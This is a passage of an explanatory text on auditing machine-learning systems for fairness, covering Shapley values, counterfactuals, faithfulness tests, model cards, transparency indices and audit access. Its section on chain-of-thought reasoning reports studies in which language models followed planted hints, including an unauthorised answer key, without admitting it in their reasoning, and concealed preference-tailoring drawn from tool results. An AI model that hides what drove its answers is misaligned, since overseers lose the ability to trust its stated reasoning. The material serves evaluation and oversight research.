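Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis of a widely used explanation tool called SHAP. The players are the model's inputs, and the value of input *i* is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

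*F* is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. If the inputs are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the change in expected output when *i* is revealed, averaged over every possible order. The values it assigns to all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output.

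Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of values of this additive kind has three properties: the values add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and the value assigned to an input never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. This does not fully settle which values to use, because the proof assumes that someone has already defined *v*. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the tool has to put some value in its place.

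In the conditional version, which Lundberg and Lee used as their definition, the tool draws the missing inputs from cases that share the known values. This is hard to compute, so they approximated it by drawing the missing inputs from the whole population, which gives the marginal version, also called interventional. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that the two versions are the same only when the inputs are independent.

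Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a very small example. A model has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, but reads only the first, so its output is simply *x*<sub>1</sub>. The second input is a perfect copy of the first, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. For the case (1, 1) the output is 1, and the average output is 0.5. The expected outputs are:

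| Known inputs | Conditional version | Marginal version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, revealing *x*<sub>2</sub> first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because knowing the copy means knowing the original. Revealing it second adds nothing, so *x*<sub>2</sub> gets the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25. *x*<sub>1</sub> gets 0.25 by the same reasoning. In the marginal version, *x*<sub>2</sub> adds nothing in either order and gets 0, while *x*<sub>1</sub> gets 0.5.

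### Does the model use race?

Suppose that *x*<sub>2</sub> is an applicant's race and *x*<sub>1</sub> is their district, in a city so segregated that each can be inferred from the other. The model uses only the district. The marginal version gives race a value of 0, which correctly shows that race is not an input the model uses. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model treats the races alike, because it gives everyone in one group a 1 and everyone in the other a 0.

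The conditional version gives race 0.25, which alerts the auditor to the pattern. However, it would give the same values if the model read race and ignored the district, so it can't distinguish a model that uses race directly from one that uses a proxy. The law may treat those two models differently. The marginal version can distinguish them, because it would give race 0.5 and the district 0 if the model used race directly.

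Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right, because the inputs cause the output and the question is what happens when someone changes them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the purpose. When they built a mortality model without body mass index, the conditional version still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. They suggest that this could help detect a model's hidden dependence on an excluded characteristic, but add that simpler tools such as correlation analysis can do this too.

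The usual objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on impossible cases. The example requires the input (1, 0), which never occurs, and a complicated model may behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike any in its training data. This is a weakness when inputs are closely related. Still, for an audit it seems best to use the marginal version, or change the race field directly, to find out whether the model uses race, and to compare selection rates to find out whether the groups fare differently. A model card that reports Shapley values should name the version used.

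When inputs are closely related, retraining the model can also change which of them an explanation ranks as more important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stay the same under retraining, and cover every pair. If one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on debt-to-income ratio, a faithful ranking has to differ between them. US lenders must tell refused borrowers the principal reasons, and in one of the paper's tests, 28% of those reasons changed across models when the correlation between inputs was 0.9. The result of an audit for proxies can reverse in the same way if the proxy and a legitimate input are about equally important.

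Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting inputs with nearly equal values as tied. That makes sense for a regulator who wants to know what a training procedure tends to produce. It is less useful to the borrower, whose loan was refused using a single model, because the average may describe the other models better than that one.

### Counterfactual explanations

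A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result, such as "You would have received the loan if your income had been $40,000." Wachter and colleagues proposed this method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The method searches for the smallest change that alters the decision while everything else stays the same. The applicant does not need to understand the model, and a tester can check the explanation by running the model once on the altered application.

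A counterfactual explanation can be true and still omit the most important fact. Suppose a lending model gives applicants one point per $1,000 of income, adds five points if they are White, and approves anyone with at least 40 points. A Black applicant who earns $37,000 has 37 points and is rejected. She would be approved if she earned $3,000 more, but also if she were White, because she would then have 42 points. If an explanation tool reports only the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and treats the income change as smaller, it will not mention race.

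Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes the person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. They suggest offering several different counterfactuals, which also makes it more likely that the person can act on one of them. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias than any explanation of individual decisions.

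### Four tests of faithfulness

The most direct test is to replace the inputs that the explanation ranks highest with neutral values, such as the population average, and measure how much the output changes. If replacing the top three inputs lowers an applicant's predicted risk of default from 30% to 12%, and replacing three random inputs lowers it only to 25%, the ranking has identified inputs that matter.

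Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on a loan default model trained on data from the lending site LendingClub. They replaced up to ten inputs for each applicant, and the predicted odds of default fell much further when they chose inputs by marginal Shapley values than by conditional ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks because their model was a weighted sum, for which an input's marginal value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. Replacing inputs with their averages in order of marginal value was therefore bound to work well.

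Some testers retrain the model without the removed input. This avoids unrealistic cases, but it tests a new model rather than the original. In the example with the perfect copy, a retrained model could use *x*<sub>2</sub> and lose no accuracy. The tester might then conclude that *x*<sub>1</sub> was unimportant, even though it was the only input the original model used.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a second test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. In a companion test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution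 in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that the maps from some methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's weights or its training data.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicates that verdict. It used images with several objects, and trained one network to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, highlighting the relevant object and giving different maps for a random network. Failure on ordinary images may therefore be due as much to the images as to the method. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is accurate, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong thing.

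Those images are also an example of the third test, in which the tester plants a known rule and so knows the right answer. Chen and colleagues did this with genetic data. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40, and trained a model to predict it. The conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ones did, the opposite of the result with loans. But the researchers planted the rule in the data, and the trained model may have learned to use correlated genes instead. To test whether an explanation is true to the model, a tester must first change the planted input to confirm that the model learned the rule.

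For a fairness audit, the developer could train a copy of a lending model to take 20 points off the score of every applicant from one district, then give the model's explanations to reviewers who do not know about the rule. The share of reviewers who find the rule is a useful measure of how well the whole procedure detects bias. It probably overstates how often reviewers would find a bias that a model learned by itself, because such a bias may be spread over many inputs.

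The fourth test compares several explanation methods on the same case. Their explanations often differ, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they encountered it in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

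If explanation methods that answer the same question disagree, at least one of them is unfaithful to the model. Methods that answer different questions can disagree and still be correct by their own definitions, as the two Shapley versions do on the perfect copy. Agreement doesn't prove that explanations are faithful either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more, so a developer can adjust the level of agreement. Developers can also manipulate explanation tools, so an auditor should not rely on explanations that only the developer has produced.

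### An impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether values like these can answer practical questions about a model, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the values for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the value that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the case.

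Completeness requires the values given to a model's inputs to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. If income is the only input and an applicant scores 0.6 against an average of 0.5, her income must get a value of +0.1. It gets this value whether the score rises or falls with income around her present salary, so a positive value does not mean that earning more would raise her score.

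The general proof constructs such cases deliberately. For any behaviour near the applicant and any chosen value, there is a model that behaves that way nearby and produces that value, because its behaviour further away can make up the difference. Anyone who sees only the value cannot tell the models apart. In the language of statistical tests, every rule for reading the values satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

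where both quantities refer to the rule's worst performance over all the models in question. A coin toss does as well. If a rule is at least 80% likely to detect a harmful effect of higher income in every model that has one, it cannot guarantee more than a 20% chance of clearing a model that has none.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes some values outside the small range in question. It also assumes that the models under consideration are flexible enough to behave in any specified way nearby and follow different straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not. The credit models in which a higher income can never lower the score also fail it, at least for the question of whether a higher income raises or lowers the score, because the developer has already ruled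 out one of the answers.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how the methods do on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues examined this too. For a family of very simple curves with a random coefficient, they proved that complete and linear methods give the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods correctly identified which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both tests. LIME and simple slopes could do better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

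Testers can also change the model's inputs and compare its outputs, instead of relying on an explanation. To learn whether more income would help an applicant, a tester can make 20 copies of the application with slightly different incomes and compare the scores. A matched-pair test does the same with a name. Testing combinations of inputs takes many more runs, but answering a single question about one person takes little computation, and the result is hard to misread.

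### Whether explanations help people notice unfair decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help the people who use it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) showed 350 people a model's predictions and asked them to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers had deliberately biased the model against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay.

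The explanations were charts of how much each input had contributed, calculated from the model's own weights, so they were faithful to the model. They helped participants notice the bias when the chart listed gender, but not when it listed the university. In both settings, though, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women than those who did not, and their decisions became less equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a prediction instead of questioning it. Accuracy rose, but the researchers had built the same bias into the repayment outcomes, so following the model counted as correct.

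Disclosure helped only when participants who saw universities were told both that the model was biased and how strongly each university was associated with women. They were then more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions became fairer only if they also had the explanations. The participants were paid online workers, not loan officers, and the bias was fairly crude, so professionals might do better or worse.

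Earlier studies reviewed by Goyal and colleagues had mixed results. In one, explanations that highlighted protected characteristics made people override the model more often, even where this made the results less fair. In another, people who had seen explanations continued to make less fair decisions after the researchers took the model away. But Ribeiro and colleagues found that non-experts with LIME explanations could pick the better of two text classifiers. Spotting an irrelevant word may be easier than spotting a proxy for gender. An organisation that relies on staff to catch unfair decisions should therefore test the staff and the explanations together.

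### Testing a language model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Although this looks like an explanation, nothing forces the model to list everything that influenced its answer. The standard check is a hint test, in which the tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. Among the cases where the model switches to that answer, the faithfulness rate is the share in which its reasoning mentions the hint.

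Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the test with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). Models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with hints. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint, from 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer to 79.4% for the unauthorised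 answer key. The number of active parameters, a measure of a model's size, explained very little of the variation.

These percentages depend heavily on the test's setup and scoring. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure, perhaps because his hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge was more lenient. Changing only the judge can also change how the models rank. Young's main judge, another language model, ranked Qwen3.5-27B seventh with 68.3%, while a procedure that began with a keyword search ranked it first with 98.9%. A developer that publishes a single faithfulness rate should also publish the hints and the scoring instructions.

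Final answers can be even less informative than the reasoning. A keyword count found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A borrower who receives only the final answer may therefore not learn about the hint, even if the reasoning recorded it.

Checking for a mention is also a weak test, because a model can mention a fact without stating that it acted on it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. The study gave 15 models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. For example, if half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning states this decision in 60% of those,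 then 20% of all answers follow the preference with no such statement in the reasoning.

In some runs the sign appeared in the user's message, and in others it came from a tool, such as a search of the user's email. All 15 models disclosed the decision less often when the sign came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material instead of reading a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Both patterns held with a second judge, although the absolute rates differed. This matters for hiring software that looks up candidates' profiles by itself, although the study tested users' preferences and not candidates' race or sex.

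Hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful explanations without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer "yes" again when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be the real reason for its answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

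Other tests intervene on the reasoning itself. A tester can cut it short or insert a mistake, and if the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did not produce it. Young cites work on Claude models in which the effect of such changes varied considerably by task. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the written reasoning with the model's internal computation and trains a classifier to detect where the two diverge. This could catch omissions that no one thought to test for, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors seldom have.

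An employer can add a simple version of the hint test to its matched pairs by reading the model's reasoning wherever changing the name reversed the decision. If the reasoning mentions race or sex, the employer has a clear lead. If it does not, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, the reversal is still evidence that the name affected the decision.

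## Documenting the model and scoring the disclosure

After the tests, only the evaluator has the results, and other people need them in a form they can use. An employer considering the model wants to know whether it suits the people who apply there, a regulator may want to question the developer, and the developer's staff will have to compare the next version with this one.

### Model cards and related documents

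*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the usual format for describing a trained model, a one- or two-page document that accompanies it. At the time, developers published little about their models' errors, and biases in commercial systems were found only after the systems had harmed people. The template has nine sections: model details (including version and date), intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that might affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

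The fairness results belong under quantitative analyses, first for single groups and then for combinations. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1976 lawsuit over discrimination against Black women at General Motors. The suit failed because the judges looked at women and Black people separately. The company had hired both, but the women were White secretaries and the Black people were male factory workers.

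The template's intended readers include developers, buyers, policymakers and the people the model affects. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) notes a concern that cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than they suit the people affected. A rejected applicant will probably get little from a table of false positive rates, so a short summary in plain words would help.

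Other documents cover what a model card leaves out. Datasheets and data cards describe a dataset's contents and purpose, and how its creators collected and processed it. A hospital using the health-care tool that predicted costs instead of illness would have learned more from a clear statement of what the label measured than from any accuracy figure. A system card describes a whole product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea. The rationale is that risk depends on the data, the model and the product together. The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks support this, since the same models showed more bias when the prompt described the employer. AI companies now also call the long reports they publish with new language models "system cards", including the reports with the bias results described earlier.

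The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and provide information to companies that build on the models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the Act demands little public disclosure from these developers. The main thing they must publish is a summary of the training data. These duties took effect in August 2025, and penalties are due to begin a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documentation.

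### Two entries for the same result

Take the screening model that selected 50% of group A and 38% of group B. A poor entry in its card might read:

> *We tested the model for bias and found that it performs equally well for all groups.*

The developer could defend this sentence by pointing to the equal true positive rates. A good entry for the same test would be:

> *Version 4.1, cut-off at 70 points, tested 12 March 2026. Sample: 1,000 held-out applications for sales jobs in New York, 600 from group A and 400 from group B (self-reported). Selection rates: 50% and 38%. Impact ratio: 0.76 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.88). True positive rate: 80% in both groups (95% interval for the difference, −8.5 to +8.5 percentage points). Precision: 80% and 63%. Not tested: combinations of groups, other jobs.*

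A reader can see from this entry that "equally well" is true for one measure and false for two others, and can check which version and jobs the result covers.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that separates such entries. A report gets 0 if it contains no evaluation of a topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. The poor entry would get 1, a bare "impact ratio 0.76" would get 2, and the full entry should get 3.

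### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known disclosure score, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, rates companies instead of individual cards. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023. Foundation models are general models, such as Google's Gemini, that people adapt to many tasks. The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the December 2025 edition, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its later use. Each indicator has written criteria and an example of an adequate disclosure.

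The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public information. Two people then independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could respond to their draft scores, and the corrections and additions they sent raised the average score by 9.7 points.

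The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Six companies have appeared in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
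| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The scores of 58 and 41 are not directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

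Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Wan and colleagues also found that companies say much more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and just one, IBM, published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization.

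### What published cards contain and omit

Most studies of individual model cards use Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a large study by Liang and colleagues, which found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from the site. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability. Cards are also hard to compare because developers use different headings. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different section names.

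In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared model cards with the requirements of ethical guidelines. They drew 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, and existing cards and studies of those cards. They then checked ten cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models trending on Hugging Face. The five praised cards together met 13 of the requirements and the five trending ones met 11. All ten included some information on the quality of their data, training or results. None covered explainability, and their sections on fairness contained little more than warnings of possible bias, with no description of how the developers had looked for it.

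Ten cards are too few to estimate how common these omissions are. Some requirements, such as explaining how staff can override a prediction, also suit a finished product better than a bare model. But the template contributes to the omissions too, because Mitchell and colleagues' original version covers only 20 of the 43 requirements. A developer could complete every section and still leave out more than half.

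Reuel and colleagues studied a larger sample of 186 reports that developers had issued with their models, scoring each from 0 to 3 on seven social impacts, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. The average score for bias was 1.5 in the first quarter of 2023, 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025. Some of these quarterly averages cover as few as four models, so neither the decline nor the recovery is certain. Reporting also changed within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

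The study also covered 248 later sources, mostly by outside researchers. Outside evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own reports. Part of that difference is probably due to the method, because the team found outside studies by searching for work on each topic. Those studies would rarely score 0, whereas a developer's report got a 0 for every topic it left out.

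### What a disclosure score measures

A disclosure score measures what a company publishes. A vendor that published an impact ratio of 0.40 with full details would earn full marks, while a vendor with an unpublished ratio of 0.95 would earn none. Reuel and colleagues state that they assessed whether developers reported an evaluation, not whether it was sound. The same limit applies to the checklists used in 9 of the 28 studies covered by *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Karanxha and Ofem, 2025), which found them to be the most common way of measuring transparency.

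The part of IBM's risk evaluation disclosure that Wan and colleagues quote gives the model a score for each of seven harms, including 0.85 for discrimination, and states that high scores are good. It omits the groups compared, the sample size and any uncertainty interval, and it refers to Granite 3.0, although the Index assessed IBM on Granite 3.3. IBM disclosed more than almost any of its competitors, but an employer could not tell from the discrimination score whether the model treats women's CVs fairly.

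Scores also depend on which items the checklist includes and how it weights them. Mamirov and colleagues built a 100-point scale and had three language models score public documents by majority vote. xAI got about 80%, compared with 14 out of 100 in the Index. The two exercises covered different versions of xAI's model and used different questions, so both scores may be right. Fairness and bias tests are worth only 3 points on the Mamirov scale, and the Index has no separate indicator for them, so a company could score very well on either without publishing any comparison between groups.

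Outsiders may still be able to examine a model whose developer scores low. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 in the Index, but both let anyone download the models it assessed. An evaluator can run matched pairs on those models without the company's permission, which may reveal more about bias than a well-written card would. Running the models won't reveal where the training data came from, so the evaluator still depends on the developer for that information.

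### Why a company might prefer silence

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that documenting a weakness helps regulators, plaintiffs and competitors find it, and that a risk a company documents but does not fix can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged. In the example, a rejected applicant's lawyer could quote the ratio of 0.76 from the vendor's card, but would have no figure to quote against a competitor with a ratio of 0.60 that wrote only that it takes bias seriously.

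Papakonstantinou and colleagues give no data on how often this happens, and they are arguing for certification as the remedy. But developers' private comments fit their argument. In ten interviews by Reuel and colleagues, one developer said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator. Companies also have reasons unrelated to bias for withholding information. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about training data, and Google told them that details of its computing power could reveal trade secrets.

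The first reason for disclosure is to protect the people who are harmed when a vendor withholds results. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.76 does not by itself change which applicants a model rejects, but an employer that knows the figure can test the model on its own applicants or buy another one.

Disclosure can also benefit companies whose customers ask for it. In the Index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks. The evidence is weak because it rests on four companies, one of which, Amazon, scored only 39. Still, if more buyers treated a missing fairness result as a bad sign, vendors with decent results would gain by publishing them.

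Buyers can't easily do this while each vendor chooses what to report. If every vendor had to publish the same measures, staying silent would lose much of its advantage, because the competitor would have to publish its 0.60. The EU's mandatory public summary won't achieve this, since it covers training data, not test results. Reuel and colleagues recommend standard templates and "safe harbour" laws to protect companies that report in good faith. Such protection should be narrow. Shielding vendors from penalties for publishing bad results could encourage honesty, but rejected applicants shouldn't have to give up the right to sue over the discrimination itself in exchange.

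## Auditing the evaluation and assigning responsibility

A vendor that writes its own model card chooses which tests to run and which results to print. In an audit, other people check the system, or the vendor's claims about it, against a stated standard. An audit creates accountability in Bovens's sense, a relation between an actor and a forum, only if someone can question the vendor and act on the findings. Even a thorough audit report does not create such a relation if nobody outside the company can ask about it. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) applies a relational view to the documents that algorithm assessments produce.

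The screening model with the impact ratio of 0.76 involves several of these relations. The vendor's engineers answer to its managers, who can delay a release. The vendor answers to the employer, which can cancel the contract. The employer answers to a city agency that can fine it, and to a court if a rejected applicant sues. An employer that never obtained the vendor's test records may be liable for a result it cannot explain.

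### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a five-stage procedure for a company to audit its own AI system before launch. A dedicated team of employees conducts the audit, with help from the people building the product. The paper illustrates the stages with two invented products: a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

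In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles the company has promised to follow. They write an ethical review and an assessment of who might be harmed and how badly, but barely examine the system itself. A screening tool needs much closer examination than a photo booth, because a faulty one can leave a child in danger or break up a family, whereas a faulty photo booth annoys customers.

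The auditors then map the system and the people behind it by recording who built each part, interviewing the engineers, and starting a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. For the booth, one possible failure is not detecting some autistic people's smiles. The interviews can also uncover ethical decisions that nobody recognized as ethical. For example, an engineer who tunes the abuse tool to produce fewer false alarms has accepted that it will miss more real cases.

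In the third stage, the auditors collect the documents, or "artefacts", that the product team should already have, including a model card and a datasheet for the training data. If one is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or require the team to write it. The datasheet for the booth shows that the training photos were fairly balanced by gender, but that 78% of the people in them were 45 or younger.

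Testing comes fourth, and the failure analysis determines which tests the auditors run first. They choose inputs likely to make the system fail, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the final stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. The booth might go ahead after retraining on more varied photos, while the company might cancel the abuse tool. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea borrowed from the medical device industry, so a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions.

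Because both products are invented, the paper doesn't show that such audits change what companies launch. Internal auditors can see training data and earlier model versions that outsiders rarely see, and they can act before the product harms anyone, but they work for the company they are auditing. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against audits that merely manage a company's reputation. They don't specify how close to parity is close enough, so the company has to set its threshold before the testing stage.

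### Records that let someone repeat the test

An outsider with the audit file should be able to rerun a fairness test and get the same counts. The file should also identify who decided what to do about the result. It therefore needs at least the following:

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The claim and its threshold, dated before the first test | The tester can choose a flattering measure after seeing the results |
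| The exact model version and cut-off, plus the full prompt and settings for a language model | A rerun may test a different system |
| The test cases, the reasons for excluding any, and the rules for assigning people to groups | A rerun may count different people |
| The test code and the version of any model used as a grader | Nobody can trace the cause of a changed count |
| The model's output for every case | Nobody can calculate a measure that the tester left out |
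| A log of every comparison, including unfavourable ones | The company can run twenty tests and publish one |
| The name of the person who approved the release, the results they saw and their reasons | Each department can say that another one decided |
| Every unresolved fault, with an owner and a deadline | The same fault can return in the next version |

A rerun of the screening model on the same 1,000 applications should select the same 452 people. If it selects 447, the auditor can compare the new outputs with the saved ones case by case to find where they differ. Language models' outputs often vary between runs. A supplier may also withdraw the version that the company tested, leaving the saved outputs as the only evidence. In Europe, the duty to delete sensitive data may also prevent an exact rerun, but a company can still keep the total counts for each group.

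The person named as responsible should be someone who could have refused the release. The analyst who ran the test can explain how she got a result of 0.76, but she can't answer for a manager's decision to release the model anyway.

### External audits and levels of access

An external audit should start with an agreement on the standard to apply, what the auditor may examine, and who decides what to publish. The auditor then tries to reproduce the company's own figures and runs further tests the company did not choose. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, but the published report should disclose any changes the company demanded. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* bases its approach on financial auditing, in which an accountant checks a company's statements against fixed criteria.

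What the auditor can discover depends on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can reveal, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Choose inputs and read the outputs | Changing the name on a CV reverses a decision |
| Some internal information ("grey-box") | Also see, for instance, the probability of each answer | A name lowers the chance of "yes" from 90% to 60%, though the answer is still "yes" |
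| The whole model ("white-box") | Examine its internal activity and retrain it | The model is inferring race from a college, as in Karvonen and Marks's study |
| Training data and company records ("outside-the-box") | Read data, code, documents and internal test results | A health-care tool predicts cost instead of illness |

An auditor may have access to only the company's records or only the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that query access should be the minimum, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and works for any type of model. But nobody can try every possible input, so the auditor tends to find only the faults they thought to look for. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying problem. Queries also cannot show whether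 a reply comes from the model alone or has been changed by a filter. If a filter blocks biased replies, the product may pass the audit, and the bias may reappear when another customer uses the model without the filter.

An auditor with access to the whole model can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, instead of guessing. Retraining the model slightly can also reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't. Google argued against this kind of scrutiny in 2021, telling the EU that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Source code does reveal little about how a trained neural network behaves, but that is no argument against examining the network itself or its training data.

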